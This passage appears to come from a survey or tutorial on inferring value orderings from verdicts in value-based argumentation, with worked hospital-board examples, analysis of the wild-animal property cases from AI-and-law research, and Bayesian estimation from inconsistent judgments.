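The definition covers only acceptance, although rejecting *a* is the most revealing verdict in the example. One can cover rejections by adding an argument that promotes health and that only *a* attacks. The board accepts this new argument exactly when it rejects *a*, and T > P, P > H and T > H are all critical for the new argument.

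Dunne and Bench-Capon also define a critical set, a list of preferences such that some ordering satisfying all of them accepts the argument and every ordering that breaks any of them rejects it. A critical set is equivalent to a list of critical pairs, because if each preference on the list is forced, any ordering that accepts the argument satisfies them all. Critical sets therefore can't express "at least one of these two values ranks above health" either.

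Recognising a critical pair is the Dᵖ-complete problem described earlier, which combines finding one ordering with ruling out others. The proof in Bench-Capon and colleagues shows where both parts come from. It combines two logical formulas, F and G, with a new variable *z* to form "(not *z* or F) and (*z* or G)". Only F still has to be satisfied if *z* is true, and only G if *z* is false, so the combined formula can be satisfied with *z* true but not with *z* false exactly when F has a solution and G has none. In the earlier translation of formulas into arguments, *z* is true when its Yes value outranks its No value. Yes over No is therefore a critical pair for the final argument exactly when F has a solution and G has none.

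Someone observing a real audience has a slightly easier task. If the audience accepted the argument using a value ordering, she already knows that an accepting ordering exists. To show that a preference is forced, she only has to show that no ordering with the opposite preference would also accept the argument. This is still hard in general, because it includes the problem of showing that a formula has no solution. A single counterexample is enough to show that a preference is not forced, but finding one can also be hard.

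All this becomes easy if she knows the whole accepted set. To test whether a preference is forced, she adds the opposite preference to the conditions and tries to rank the values from the top. For {*a*, *b*, *d*}, privacy must already come after thrift. Adding the condition that thrift must come after privacy makes the ranking impossible, so T > P is forced. If she instead adds the condition that thrift must come after health, the method can still rank the values as health, thrift, privacy, so T > H is not forced. With ten values, testing every pair in both directions takes 90 runs.

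### One attack in the insulin case

A small change in the attacks can determine whether an audience's verdicts reveal anything about its value ordering. One example is the four-argument insulin case in Dunne and Bench-Capon's paper on FIND AUDIENCE, where one of the printed attacks looked like a slip. Danger and need promote life, while property and replacement promote property. As printed, need attacks danger, danger attacks replacement, replacement attacks property, and property attacks need.

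If life ranks higher, property's attack on need fails. Need is then accepted and defeats danger, so replacement is also accepted and defeats property. If property ranks higher, danger's attack on replacement fails. Replacement is then accepted and defeats property, so need is also accepted and defeats danger. Both orderings accept need and replacement and reject danger and property, so the audience's verdicts on these four arguments can't show which value it prefers. According to the paper, however, the two orderings lead to different sets.

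Dunne and Bench-Capon use the same example in their paper on critical pairs, but there need rather than danger attacks replacement, and the reason given is almost word for word the same. With this attack, an audience that ranks life above property accepts need and property, and one that ranks property above life accepts need and replacement, which are the results both papers state.

A second sign suggests that the other version is a misprint. Both papers state that without values, the framework has no nonempty preferred extension. This is true if need attacks replacement, because need, replacement and property then form a cycle of three. But the attacks printed in the FIND AUDIENCE paper form a cycle of four, which has two nonempty preferred extensions.

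With the corrected attack, an observer can infer the audience's whole ordering from a single verdict on property or replacement. An observer who used the misprinted framework would conclude that no ordering fits if the audience accepted property, and otherwise that the ordering can't be known.

### Facts that look like values

People who agree on values can reach different verdicts because their beliefs differ. This problem affects Bench-Capon and colleagues' comparison of Coleman and Christie, which uses the twelve-argument version of the insulin case. The values in that version are Hal's life (LH), Carla's life (LC), Hal's wealth (WH) and Carla's wealth (WC).

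Suppose Hal has no money. On the paper's reading, Coleman thinks that Hal should then leave the insulin, since he can't compensate Carla, whereas Christie thinks he may take it. The paper builds a position for each of them with its dialogue procedure:

| | Coleman | Christie |
|---|---|---|
| Starting verdict | Hal should not take the insulin | Hal should take the insulin |
| Assumed fact about Hal | he has no money | he has no money |
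| Arguments added in the dialogue | Carla has no money | Carla has money, and she should buy more insulin to save her own life |
| Preference added in the dialogue | LC > WH | LH > WC |

The paper concludes that Coleman and Christie disagree about whose interests to favour, with Coleman choosing Carla's and Christie choosing Hal's. The preferences in the table do not establish this, because they concern different pairs of values and one person can hold both. Six of the 24 orderings are consistent with both preferences, as are three of the five audiences that the paper lists.

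The two positions also contain opposite claims about whether Carla has money, and that difference alone could explain the verdicts, because the ordering LC > LH > WC > WH gives both. If Carla has no money, every reply to the argument that Hal endangers her life fails, because each depends on someone being able to pay for more insulin. Her life ranks above Hal's, so he should not take the insulin, which is Coleman's verdict. If Carla has money, her life is not in danger. The only remaining objection is that she would have to spend her money, and Hal's life outranks that, so he should take the insulin, which is Christie's verdict.

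The dialogue procedure encourages this confusion. It treats both claims about Carla's money as optional, so each side can adopt the one it needs. The proponent is also supposed to try adding an argument before committing to a preference. In the dialogue that builds Christie's position, the opponent objects that Carla may die. The proponent answers that she can buy more insulin, then adds that she has money. Ranking Hal's life above Carla's would also have answered the objection, but it would have been a disagreement with Coleman about values.

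One can separate the two explanations by asking both men whether Hal should take the insulin when neither he nor Carla has any money. Accepting that he should requires ranking his life above Carla's, while rejecting it requires ranking either Carla's life or her wealth above Hal's life. Assuming neither man would put wealth above a life, opposite answers would show that they rank the two lives differently. The paper's conclusion could then be right, but it would depend on a comparison between LH and LC that appears in neither dialogue.

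### Wrong labels and missing arguments

The same argument can also promote different values for different people. Bench-Capon and colleagues mention that one person may want fox hunting restored to protect livestock and another because he enjoys it. An observer who sees only that both accept the argument may misjudge which value it promotes for one of them.

In the hospital's dispute, the observer labels *d*, the argument that removing names costs too much, as promoting thrift. But the board may object to the cost because the money would otherwise pay for treatment, in which case *d* promotes health. A board that ranks health above privacy then accepts {*a*, *b*, *d*}. The observer correctly infers H > P, but she also infers T > P, which the board may not believe. She can't detect the mistake from the verdicts, because they fit her mistaken labels.

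A missing argument can do more damage, as Bench-Capon's 2002 analysis of the insulin case makes clear. It has two values and six arguments:

- Necessity (life): Hal may use another person's property to save his life.
- Compensation (property): he may do so only if he compensates Carla.
- Poverty (life): he may do so even if he is too poor to pay.
- Theft (property): even starvation is no defence against a charge of stealing food.
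- Endangerment (life): using the insulin puts Carla's life at risk.
- Innocence (life): nobody may save his own life by endangering someone else's.

An audience that ranks life above property accepts compensation, theft, endangerment and innocence. One that ranks property higher accepts all of these except endangerment, so only the verdict on endangerment distinguishes the two audiences.

As Bench-Capon notes, endangerment would drop out of the framework if Carla were a pharmacist and not a diabetic. An audience that ranks life above property would then accept necessity and poverty, while one that ranks property above life would accept compensation, theft and innocence. Suppose the real audience knows that Carla is diabetic and ranks life higher, but the observer has never heard of the danger to Carla. The observer sees the audience accept compensation, theft and innocence and reject necessity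 and poverty. In the observer's framework, this fits only the ordering that puts property above life, which is the reverse of the audience's actual ordering.

The number of orderings that fit measures uncertainty only if the framework is right, so the inference can be unsound even when only one ordering fits.

The observer may also be wrong about which arguments attack which. Kaci and van der Torre (2008) prove in *Preference-based argumentation* that a set of attacks and a ranking of the arguments determine exactly one set of defeats, but that the same defeats can usually come from several combinations of attacks and rankings. In their smallest example, A defeats B either because A attacks B and the two rank equally, or because they attack each other and A ranks higher. If the observer doesn't know whether B attacks A, she can't tell from the defeat whether A ranks higher.

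### Ties

The orderings so far have not allowed ties. If values can tie, three values can be ranked in 13 ways instead of six. Much of what seemed certain then no longer follows, because a successful attack shows only that the attacked argument's value does not rank above the attacking argument's value.

When ties were excluded, the accepted set {*b*, *d*} fit only T > P > H. With ties allowed, it fits four rankings. One of them ranks all three values equally, so the board may be indifferent among the three values.

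A failed attack is better evidence than a successful one, because it requires a strict preference. If the board accepts {*a*, *b*, *d*}, it accepts *a* despite *b*'s attack, so it must rank health strictly above privacy, but it need only rank thrift at least as high as privacy. If it accepts {*a*, *c*, *d*}, it must rank privacy strictly above thrift. The sets that leave more orderings open when ties are excluded are the ones that still establish a strict preference when ties are allowed.

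Ties between values can also explain verdicts that no value ordering could. Bench-Capon proves that when one argument in a cycle of three has a different value from the other two, it is accepted whichever value ranks higher. If the values tie, all three attacks succeed and none of the arguments can be accepted. Kaci and van der Torre point out that Bench-Capon's notion of objective acceptance leaves out ties and values that the audience has not compared. An observer who finds that no ordering fits should therefore check for ties before concluding that the audience is not judging by values.

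### Adding values to improve the fit

When verdicts don't fit any ordering, splitting one value label into two may make them fit. In the extreme case, where every argument has its own value, some ordering can explain almost any accepted set. The only requirements are that each rejected argument has an accepted attacker and that the attacks between accepted arguments form no cycle. The ordering then ranks the accepted arguments' values above the rejected ones'. When one accepted argument attacks another, it ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, so the attack fails.

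With four separate values instead of three, the hospital's dispute has five possible accepted sets instead of three, and two of the five contain both *b* and *c*. But each set narrows down the ordering less. There are now 24 possible orderings, and {*b*, *d*} fits six of them, where before it fit only one. If all 24 are equally likely, seeing the whole accepted set leaves about six possible orderings on average.

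An observer can justify splitting a label if she has an independent reason to think that two arguments appeal to different values. If her only reason is that the verdicts didn't fit her ordering, the extra value explains them after the fact and makes it harder for later verdicts to count against the ordering.

### Choosing one ordering by default

An observer who needs a single answer must pick one of the fitting orderings. The 2004 version of FIND AUDIENCE picks one arbitrarily. Kaci and van der Torre instead assume default knowledge about preferences and use fixed rules from research on default reasoning to find what they call the most likely preference order. Their optimistic rule ranks every argument as high as the known preferences allow, and their pessimistic rule ranks each one as low as those preferences allow. Each rule gives a unique ranking, usually with ties.

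The two rules can lead to different verdicts. In one of their examples, arguments A, B and C promote different values, and all that is known is that A's value ranks above B's. B and C attack each other. The optimistic rule puts C level with A and above B, so C defeats B and the accepted arguments are A and C. The pessimistic rule puts C level with B, so B and C defeat each other and only A is accepted. (These are the grounded extensions.)

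Neither rule always accepts more arguments than the other. If the only attacks are between A and C, the optimistic rule has them defeat each other and accepts only B, while the pessimistic rule ranks A above C and accepts A and B.

The same idea applies to the hospital board's values. If the board accepts {*a*, *c*, *d*}, the only preference this forces is privacy over thrift. The optimistic rule puts health level with privacy, above thrift, while the pessimistic rule puts health level with thrift, below privacy. Both rankings reproduce the board's verdicts. Suppose the board next considers an argument for buying a scanner because it would find cancers earlier, and the only objection is that it costs too much. The board accepts the argument under the optimistic ranking and rejects it under the pessimistic one.

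The difference comes entirely from the rule, because the verdicts on the records contain no evidence about health and thrift. A default is reasonable if something has to be decided and the observer has grounds for the assumption behind it. She should still report the forced preferences separately so that nobody mistakes the rest of the ranking for a finding.

### Choosing the next question

If the observer can ask the board for another verdict, she should choose a question that divides the fitting orderings as evenly as possible. Before she knows anything about the patient-records dispute, with all six orderings equally likely, her options compare as follows:

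| Argument to ask about | Orderings left if accepted | Orderings left if rejected | Average left |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 5 | 1 | 4.33 |
| *b* or *c* | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *d* | 6 | cannot happen | 6 |

She should ask about *b* or *c* first, even though the dispute is about *a*. If the board accepts *b*, it is worth asking about *a* next, to distinguish {*a*, *b*, *d*} from {*b*, *d*}. If the board rejects *b*, she can learn nothing more from these four arguments.

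After that she needs a new dispute that sets the unranked values directly against each other, such as the one over the scanner. The only argument that attacks buying it is the one about its cost, which nothing attacks, so the board accepts the purchase only if it ranks health above thrift. For a board that accepted {*a*, *b*, *d*}, the answer completes the ordering. If a board that accepted {*a*, *c*, *d*} also accepts the purchase, H > P > T and P > H > T remain, and a further question about health and privacy would separate them. If it rejects the purchase, only P > T > H remains. Averaged over all six orderings, 1.33 orderings remain once she knows the accepted set and the scanner verdict. This assumes that the board ranks its values the same way in both disputes.

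She could also add the new conflict to the old dispute. For frameworks with two values, Bench-Capon describes how to make an argument that every ordering accepts depend on the ordering. One attacks the head of its chain, the first in a run of arguments with the same value, using an argument that promotes the other value. She could similarly attack *d* with a new health-promoting argument *e*, that cost should not matter when research saves lives. The board would then accept *d* only if it ranks thrift above health.

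But once *e* defeats *d*, it no longer matters whether *d*'s attack on *c* would have succeeded. The orderings H > P > T, P > H > T and H > T > P all give {*a*, *c*, *e*}, although the original dispute distinguished the last from the other two. The observer needs to keep the earlier verdicts or ask about the scanner separately.

Sometimes she does not need to ask another question. If she only wants to predict how the board will treat a conflict between health and privacy, the verdicts {*a*, *b*, *d*} are already enough, and how it ranks health against thrift does not matter.

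Participants in a dispute choose what to say next with a different aim from an observer who wants to infer the audience's values. Bench-Capon wrote his advice for people who want a particular argument accepted, and they are safest when it is acceptable under every ordering. An advocate who achieves this persuades the audience but learns nothing about its values. The arguments that skilled advocates put on record may therefore be less informative than those an observer would have chosen.

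## Inferring value priorities from decided court cases

Courts have to decide the disputes that people bring to them, so their records contain many choices between values that no observer had to arrange. Bench-Capon and Sartor (2003), in *A Model of Legal Reasoning with Cases Incorporating Theories and Values*, treat these decisions as evidence of how a legal system ranks the values behind its rules. Their examples are three disputes over wild animals, which Berman and Hafner introduced to research on AI and law in 1993:

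- *Keeble v Hickeringill* (England, 1707): Keeble lured ducks to his pond and shot them to sell. Hickeringill scared them away with gunfire out of malice. The court found for Keeble.
- *Pierson v Post* (New York, 1805): Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson.
- *Young v Hitchens* (England, 1844): Young, a commercial fisherman, had almost closed his net when Hitchens went through the gap and caught the fish. The court found for Hitchens.

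Keeble, Post and Young were the plaintiffs, and each claimed a right to animals he had not yet caught.

### From factors to values

Bench-Capon and Sartor's method gets from decisions to values in four steps:

1. Describe each case by its factors. A factor is a feature that gives a reason to decide for one side, and deciding for that side because of it promotes a value.
2. Turn the factors into rules. A rule links one or more factors to the side they favour, and it promotes the values of all its factors.
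3. Compare conflicting rules. If rules for opposite sides both apply to a decided case, infer that the court preferred the winner's rule.
4. Lift this preference to the values. Infer that the court preferred the set of values behind the winner's rule to the set behind the loser's. Any other pair of rules that promote the same two sets inherits the preference, including in new cases.

Rules that favor opposite sides attack each other, and an attack fails only if the attacked rule is preferred to its attacker, much as in a value-based argumentation framework. A theory consists of the chosen cases, factors, rules and preferences. It explains a decision if one of its rules supports the outcome and no other rule that applies to the case defeats that rule.

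The wild-animal cases have four factors:

| Factor | Favours | Value | *Keeble* | *Pierson* | *Young* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had not caught the animal | defendant | clarity | yes | yes | yes |
| Plaintiff was earning his living | plaintiff | economic activity | yes | no | yes |
| Plaintiff was on his own land | plaintiff | property | yes | no | no |
| Defendant was earning his living | defendant | economic activity | no | no | yes |

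Clarity here means clear law, which discourages needless lawsuits. *Pierson* has only one factor, so no rules conflict and the decision reveals no preference. In *Keeble*, the plaintiff won without having caught the ducks, so something outweighed clarity. Bench-Capon and Sartor imagine how the two sides in *Young* would argue while the case is still undecided, to show how much depends on what outweighed clarity in *Keeble*.

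### Two theories that explain all three decisions

Young's side can argue that Keeble won because he was earning his living, so economic activity outranks clarity. On this argument, Young should win too, because he was also earning his living.

Hitchens's side has two possible replies. One, the land theory, is that Keeble also owned the land. His victory then shows only that economic activity and property together outrank clarity, and Young had no property at stake. To win, Hitchens must also argue that clarity outranks economic activity alone.

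The other reply, the competition theory, is that Hitchens was also earning his living. Hitchens can concede that economic activity outranks clarity, because both values support his case and only economic activity supports Young's.

Both theories explain all three decisions, but they rank clarity and economic activity in opposite ways. Bench-Capon and Sartor favour the competition theory, which Berman and Hafner seem to have attributed to the judges in *Young*. It adds only a preference for two values together over one of them alone, which is plausible if all values are good. Bench-Capon and Sartor call the land theory's added preference arbitrary because no precedent supports it. That criticism holds only until the court decides *Young*, because afterwards anyone who leaves out Hitchens's livelihood can derive the same preference from *Young* itself.

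A further case could distinguish between the theories. Suppose someone hunts ducks for a living on common land, and a neighbour scares the ducks away out of malice. The hunter wins under the competition theory and loses under the land theory.

Without such a case, Bench-Capon and Sartor would compare theories by how many decisions they explain, whether their preferences are consistent, how few factors they need and how few arbitrary preferences they add. Using few factors is risky, because an opponent can bring in an omitted factor and undo the explanation, as the land theory does to Young's argument. Bench-Capon and Sartor think one has to read the judgments to find out which factors mattered.

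To rank single values, an observer also needs a way to compare sets of values. Bench-Capon and Sartor describe a method proposed by Henry Prakken, whose *An exercise in formalising teleological case-based reasoning* (2002) compares conflicting precedents by their values. In this method, one set beats another if every value found only in the losing set ranks below some value found only in the winning set.

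Under this rule, *Keeble* requires property, economic activity or both to outrank clarity. The same either-or condition arises when a rejected argument has several accepted attackers. *Young* adds no constraint, because Young's only value is also on Hitchens's side. Four of the six orderings of the three values therefore fit all the decisions, and no preference between two values holds in all four.

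### The cases as value-based frameworks

In *Try To See It My Way*, Bench-Capon models the three cases by their arguments instead of their factors, and infers more from the decisions. He adds two values: useful activity, such as hunting foxes, and the proper role of the courts.

*Pierson* now contains two conflicting arguments. One is that a hunter need not have seized the animal, because the law should encourage useful activity. The other is that the hunter must have possession, because the law should be clear. The majority chose clarity and a dissenting judge chose useful activity, so explaining the decision requires ranking clarity above useful activity.

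Bench-Capon reads *Keeble* in two ways. The court protected either Keeble's land, which implies that property outranks clarity, or his livelihood, which implies that economic activity outranks clarity. Both readings assume the preference in *Pierson*.

*Young* is more complicated:

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Not caught: Young had not caught the fish | clarity | Young's claim, unfair |
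| Prospect: he was about to catch them | clarity | not caught |
| Livelihood: he was earning his living | economic activity | not caught |
| Competition: Hitchens was competing with him | economic activity | prospect, livelihood |
| Unfair: the competition was unfair | economic activity | competition |
| Courts: judges should not rule on what is unfair | role of the courts | unfair |

Bench-Capon shows that without the last argument, which appeals to the court's proper role, Young would win under any ranking of the values. Since Hitchens won, the court must have ranked its proper role above economic activity.

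The framework also requires a second preference. Once the courts argument has defeated the unfairness argument, the audience accepts the competition argument. That argument defeats the livelihood argument, which promotes the same value, but it defeats the prospect argument only if economic activity outranks clarity. Otherwise the prospect argument survives and Young wins. The decision therefore fits only one ordering of the three values: the role of the courts, then economic activity, then clarity.

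Bench-Capon concludes from the three cases that the role of the courts outranks both property and economic activity, that both of these outrank clarity, and that clarity outranks useful activity. His preferences about property do not follow from the frameworks. No argument about property conflicts with one about the role of the courts, and because *Young* already requires economic activity to outrank clarity, *Keeble* no longer requires property to do so. Property can therefore go anywhere in the ordering, so five orderings fit the frameworks, whereas Bench-Capon's conclusion allows only two.

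Even these results depend on which arguments the observer includes. In *Pierson*, the defendant's side also argued that pursuit is not enough, appealing to the value of clarity. If we add this argument to *Young* as an attack on the prospect argument, Hitchens wins unless economic activity ranks first among the three values. Four of the six possible orderings then fit the decision, instead of one.

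In *Case Law in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon and Modgil include that argument in a larger framework for these and other animal cases. They argue for an ordering that puts clarity above economic activity. This ordering fits all three decisions if the framework for *Young* includes the pursuit argument, but not otherwise.

Combining the cases also assumes that the courts ranked values the same way. The decisions span 137 years and two countries, and Bench-Capon's readings of *Keeble* rely on a preference that a New York court expressed almost a century later. He says that rankings differ between jurisdictions and change with legal culture, social attitudes and ideology.

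The values that a factor promotes can also change. Bench-Capon and Sartor suggest that hunting once contributed to productivity but may now reduce it by disrupting hiking and the hotels that serve hikers. Two courts could then decide the same facts differently even if they rank the values the same way.

### What the reason model infers

The philosopher John Horty's reason model draws narrower conclusions from precedents. According to *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, the model's basic idea is that courts must decide consistently with how earlier courts weighed the reasons before them. The model ranks reasons, which are sets of factors favouring one side, and does not require values.

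*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a precedent by its factors, its outcome and the court's reason. The reason consists of the winning side's factors that the judge considered enough to outweigh all the losing side's factors in the case. The decision therefore ranks the reason above any combination of those losing factors.

A precedent binds a later court if the new case contains every factor in the winning reason and no factor for the losing side that was absent from the precedent. Otherwise, the later court can distinguish the precedent and decide either way, unless another precedent binds it.

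A stricter version, the result model, treats all the winning side's factors as the reason. A precedent then binds only in cases at least as strong for the winning side. Prakken's *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* gives simple tests that use the differences between the precedent and the new case to determine whether a decision is forced, without searching through value orderings.

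The dispute over ducks on common land shows how much depends on the courts' reasons in *Keeble* and *Young*. The dispute's only factors are that the hunter was earning his living and had not caught the ducks. The table gives four combinations of reasons the courts could have had.

| Reason in *Keeble* | Reason in *Young* | Hunter on common land |
|---|---|---|
| livelihood and own land | not caught and defendant's livelihood | either side may win |
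| livelihood | not caught and defendant's livelihood | hunter must win |
| livelihood and own land | not caught | hunter must lose |
| livelihood | not caught | the precedents contradict each other |

In the first row, neither precedent binds because the hunter lacks Keeble's land and his neighbour lacks Hitchens's livelihood. The judge may therefore develop the law in either direction, and an observer learns something new from the choice. The second and third rows give the same results as the competition theory and the land theory. In the last row, *Keeble* ranks livelihood above the failure to catch the animal, and *Young* reverses that order.

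An observer using the reason model has to know the court's reason as well as the outcome, and would normally look for that reason in the judge's opinion. Bench-Capon and Sartor mostly set opinions aside and look for the theory that best explains the whole body of decisions.

Even a clearly stated reason may not settle how later courts use a precedent. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, studies courts that avoid a binding precedent by reinterpreting it so that its application depends on facts of the earlier case that the earlier court had not included in its reasons. He argues that this practice exposes the reason model to criticism from two opposing directions.

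Suppose the court in *Keeble* had relied on livelihood alone, and a later court limited the precedent to people on their own land. If *Young* rested on both of the defendant's factors, this would move the common-land dispute from the second row to the first. An observer who relied on the later interpretation would infer a weaker priority than the 1707 court expressed.

### When precedents contradict each other

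Precedents can be inconsistent even under the result model, where the reasons are not in doubt. Suppose the courts had instead decided for Young and against Keeble. Keeble had the stronger claim, because he had everything in his favour that Young had, and he was also on his own land and facing an opponent who was not earning a living. The two decisions would therefore contradict each other.

They would also require contradictory outcomes in the common-land dispute. The hunter has a stronger claim than Young, because his neighbour is not earning a living, so he would have to win. But his claim is weaker than Keeble's, because he does not own the land, so he would also have to lose. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) discusses precedents with this structure, in which two earlier cases require opposite decisions in a third.

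One way to resolve such conflicts is to consider the standing of each decision. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) models which precedents are binding, which have been overruled and which are *per incuriam*, meaning that the court overlooked a precedent or rule it should have followed. Under this model, one can discard a decision that ignored a binding precedent from a higher court. In an earlier model that the paper discusses, such a violation meant that the precedents could no longer force a decision in a new case.

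Decisions may contradict each other because a judge overlooked something, rather than because priorities changed. An observer should discard decisions on legal grounds such as this before she tries to fit an ordering to the rest. If she instead discards decisions because they don't fit her ordering, the remaining precedents will support it whether or not it is right.

### Whether a choice between factors is a choice between values

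An obvious objection to Bench-Capon and Sartor's fourth step is that it infers a value ordering the court never decided on. In one of their examples, a court holds a doctor liable for harming a patient by not giving a treatment. The patient's injury is a reason to find the doctor liable, which would promote health. The doctor merely failed to act, which is a reason to find her not liable, and that would promote liberty. One theory of the decision is that health outranks liberty. But this theory would also favour compulsory vaccination over the freedom to refuse it, a question the court did not consider.

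Inferring values from factors loses information about degree. A serious injury and a mild one may both count as harm to health, but a court could easily weigh them differently against liberty. Bench-Capon and Sartor acknowledge that values may be promoted to different extents. They also leave open whether values can be ordered at all, and whether several lesser values can together outweigh a greater one.

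Under Prakken's rule for comparing sets of values, the set containing the highest-ranked value that the two sets do not share wins. If property ranks above economic activity and economic activity above clarity, property alone beats the other two together. Bench-Capon and Sartor find this reasonable for a poacher who catches a saleable animal on someone else's land, but they doubt that it holds in general. They describe an alternative by Jaap Hage that takes degrees into account but leaves some sets uncompared.

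One reply to the objection is that precedents would help little in unfamiliar cases without the fourth step. *Overview of Trevor Bench-Capon's Research* (Atkinson, Prakken and Wyner, 2013) explains that Bench-Capon based preferences between factors on values so that cases with different factors could still count as similar. The reason model can't use a precedent this way if the new case lacks the factors in the precedent's winning reason.

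In *Factors, Issues and Values*, Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe attempts to go beyond cases at least as strong as a precedent as a way to reach conclusions "not fully justified by the precedents". They thereby explain why lawyers would want the inference, but also concede that the precedents alone do not establish it.

Bench-Capon and Sartor give a better reply by treating the preferences as hypotheses. They compare a theory of the case law to a scientific theory supported by observations, and the other side can always propose a different theory. In the doctor's case, the precedent involved a contract but the new dispute does not, so the two sides can disagree about how far the precedent extends. The doctor can argue that it shows only that health and trust together outrank liberty, since holding people to their contracts promotes trust. The patient can answer that hospitals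 implicitly promise careful treatment even without a contract, so trust is at stake in both cases.

This reply works if the observer reports the preference as a hypothesis, but it does not justify saying that the court ranked health above liberty. The decision better supports the more cautious conclusion that health and trust together outrank liberty, though even that does not account for how much of each value was at stake.

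The fourth step also makes the hypothesis easier to refute, as shared value labels did in the hospital's disputes over records and cameras. If one court protects a fisherman's livelihood even though this makes the law less clear, and another insists on clear wording in a contract even though this hinders trade, the decisions imply opposite rankings of economic activity and clarity. Under the reason model, the decisions don't contradict each other, because the cases have no factors in common.

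### Tests on collections of cases

In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction and application*, Chorley and Bench-Capon tested the approach with CATE, a program for building such theories and turning them into code that decides cases. Bench-Capon, Atkinson and Chorley report in *Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* that experiments with CATE confirmed that values could be used as Bench-Capon and Sartor proposed. Theories did better when they used all the available factors. They also explained more decisions when the values had different weights, which suggests that a simple ranking omits something that matters to courts.

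A second program, AGATHA, builds theories automatically. It simulates two lawyers who take turns citing precedents and distinguishing them, and on the wild-animal cases it reproduced the sequence of theories that Bench-Capon and Sartor had built by hand. With more precedents, there are too many possible theories to generate all of them, so the search is guided by ETHEL, a scoring method that gives higher scores to theories that are simple and explain the precedents.

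*Persuasion and Value in Legal Argument* reports that the resulting theories were better than earlier hand-built ones and were over 90% accurate. This was comparable to IBP, the best method reported at the time. The article does not give the number of cases behind this figure.

The figure is weak evidence that the inferred values are the courts' own. ETHEL scores each theory on the full set of background cases, which includes the precedents used to build the theory. It also gives half credit for each case a theory leaves undecided, so a theory that decides 80 of 100 cases correctly and leaves the other 20 undecided scores 90% for explanatory power. IBP, which predicts outcomes from legal issues and factors, does about as well without ranking values.

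Some correct predictions may not depend on the inferred preferences, because CATE orders two rules alphabetically when the preferences don't determine their order. A more informative test would infer preferences from one group of cases and use them to predict decisions in another group, where the same values conflict but the factors are different.

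## Estimating orderings from inconsistent judgments

Committees, like courts, can contradict themselves. Suppose the hospital's minutes record that the board accepted *b* and *c* but rejected *a*. No value ordering fits these verdicts, because under any ordering the board would accept exactly one of *b* and *c*. The secretary may have recorded a verdict wrongly, or a member may have misunderstood an argument. An observer who still thinks the board has an ordering can look for the one that conflicts with the fewest verdicts, or assign each ordering a probability.

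### Violating as few verdicts as possible

The ordering T > P > H gives the accepted set {*b*, *d*}, so it violates only the verdict on *c*. Each of the other five orderings violates two verdicts, either those on *a* and *b* (if it gives {*a*, *c*, *d*}) or those on *a* and *c* (if it gives {*a*, *b*, *d*}). The observer would therefore choose T > P > H.

The observer may trust some verdicts more than others. *Synthesizing Argumentation Frameworks from Examples* (Niskanen, 2016) addresses a related problem, where the attacks are unknown and the data are sets of arguments that should or should not be acceptable together. Each example has a weight, and a general-purpose optimisation program looks for the attacks that minimise the total weight of the violated examples. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) does something similar for logical rules, but adds the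 length of the rules to the total to be minimised. For value orderings, one could likewise penalise each extra value label, which would discourage the observer from splitting labels just to explain away awkward verdicts.

Finding the best ordering can be hard even when every argument has a verdict. An observer might see many small disputes, each made up of an unattacked argument and a second argument that it attacks. If the two promote different values, the verdict on the second argument shows which value ranks higher. Each dispute gives one pairwise preference, and the observer wants the ordering that contradicts the fewest of them. This is the same as removing the fewest arrows from a network so that no cycle remains, a standard NP-hard problem. Ranking the values from the top would quickly show that no ordering fits every preference, but it wouldn't find the ordering that comes closest.

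There may also be no single best ordering. Suppose the board has three members, who rank the values H > P > T, P > T > H and T > H > P, and decides each small dispute by majority vote. It then prefers health to privacy, privacy to thrift, and thrift to health, each by two votes to one. Every ordering violates at least one of these preferences, and only the members' own three orderings violate just one. The verdicts conflict because the observer is looking for one ordering where there are three, not because anyone made a mistake.

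### Giving every ordering a probability

Alternatively, the observer can use Bayes' rule. She starts with a prior probability for each ordering. She multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability that a board with that ordering would produce the recorded verdict, and rescales the products to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next verdict.

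Suppose she initially considers all six orderings equally likely, and each recorded verdict has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of being the opposite of what the board's ordering implies. Each verdict then has a likelihood of 0.9 under an ordering that agrees with it and 0.1 under one that does not. The table gives the probability of each ordering, which is the same for all orderings in a column.

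| | H > P > T, P > H > T, P > T > H | H > T > P, T > H > P | T > P > H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted set | {*a*, *c*, *d*} | {*a*, *b*, *d*} | {*b*, *d*} |
| Prior | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Likelihood of accepting *b* | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Posterior | 3.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Likelihood of rejecting *a* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Posterior | 1.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Likelihood of accepting *c* | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
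| Posterior | 7.1% | 7.1% | 64.3% |

The most probable ordering is again T > P > H. With equal priors and a single error rate below 50%, the two methods always agree, because each further violation divides an ordering's probability by the same number, here nine. But the posterior also gives this ordering a 36% chance of being wrong. Each of the preferences T > P, P > H and T > H now has a probability of 79% and is no longer forced.

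Each of the six orderings implies accepting exactly one of *b* and *c*, so accepting both is equally likely under all of them. The observer would therefore have reached the same 64.3% from the rejection of *a* alone.

The posterior can also be used to predict decisions. In the earlier dispute over a cancer scanner, the board buys the scanner only if it ranks health above thrift, which now has a probability of 21%. Allowing for another 10% chance of error, the predicted probability that the minutes record a purchase is 27%.

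These results depend on the error rate. Given the same three verdicts, the probability of T > P > H is 95% if the error rate is 1%, but only 32% if it is 30%. The observer could estimate the rate by asking the board the same question twice. If errors are independent and occur 10% of the time, the two answers should differ 18% of the time. This only detects errors that differ between the two answers, though, and a member who misreads an argument will probably misread it the second time too.

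Error rates also give a principled way to set the weights in the first method. A verdict with error rate *e* should have weight log((1 − *e*)/*e*). One verdict with an error rate of 1% then outweighs five with an error rate of 30%.

### Kido and Liao's model of uncertain attacks

Hiroyuki Kido and his co-authors have used Bayes' rule to infer which arguments attack which. Kido and Liao (2022) call this the inverse problem in *A Bayesian Approach to Forward and Inverse Abstract Argumentation Problems*. They use Dung's original frameworks, which do not include values.

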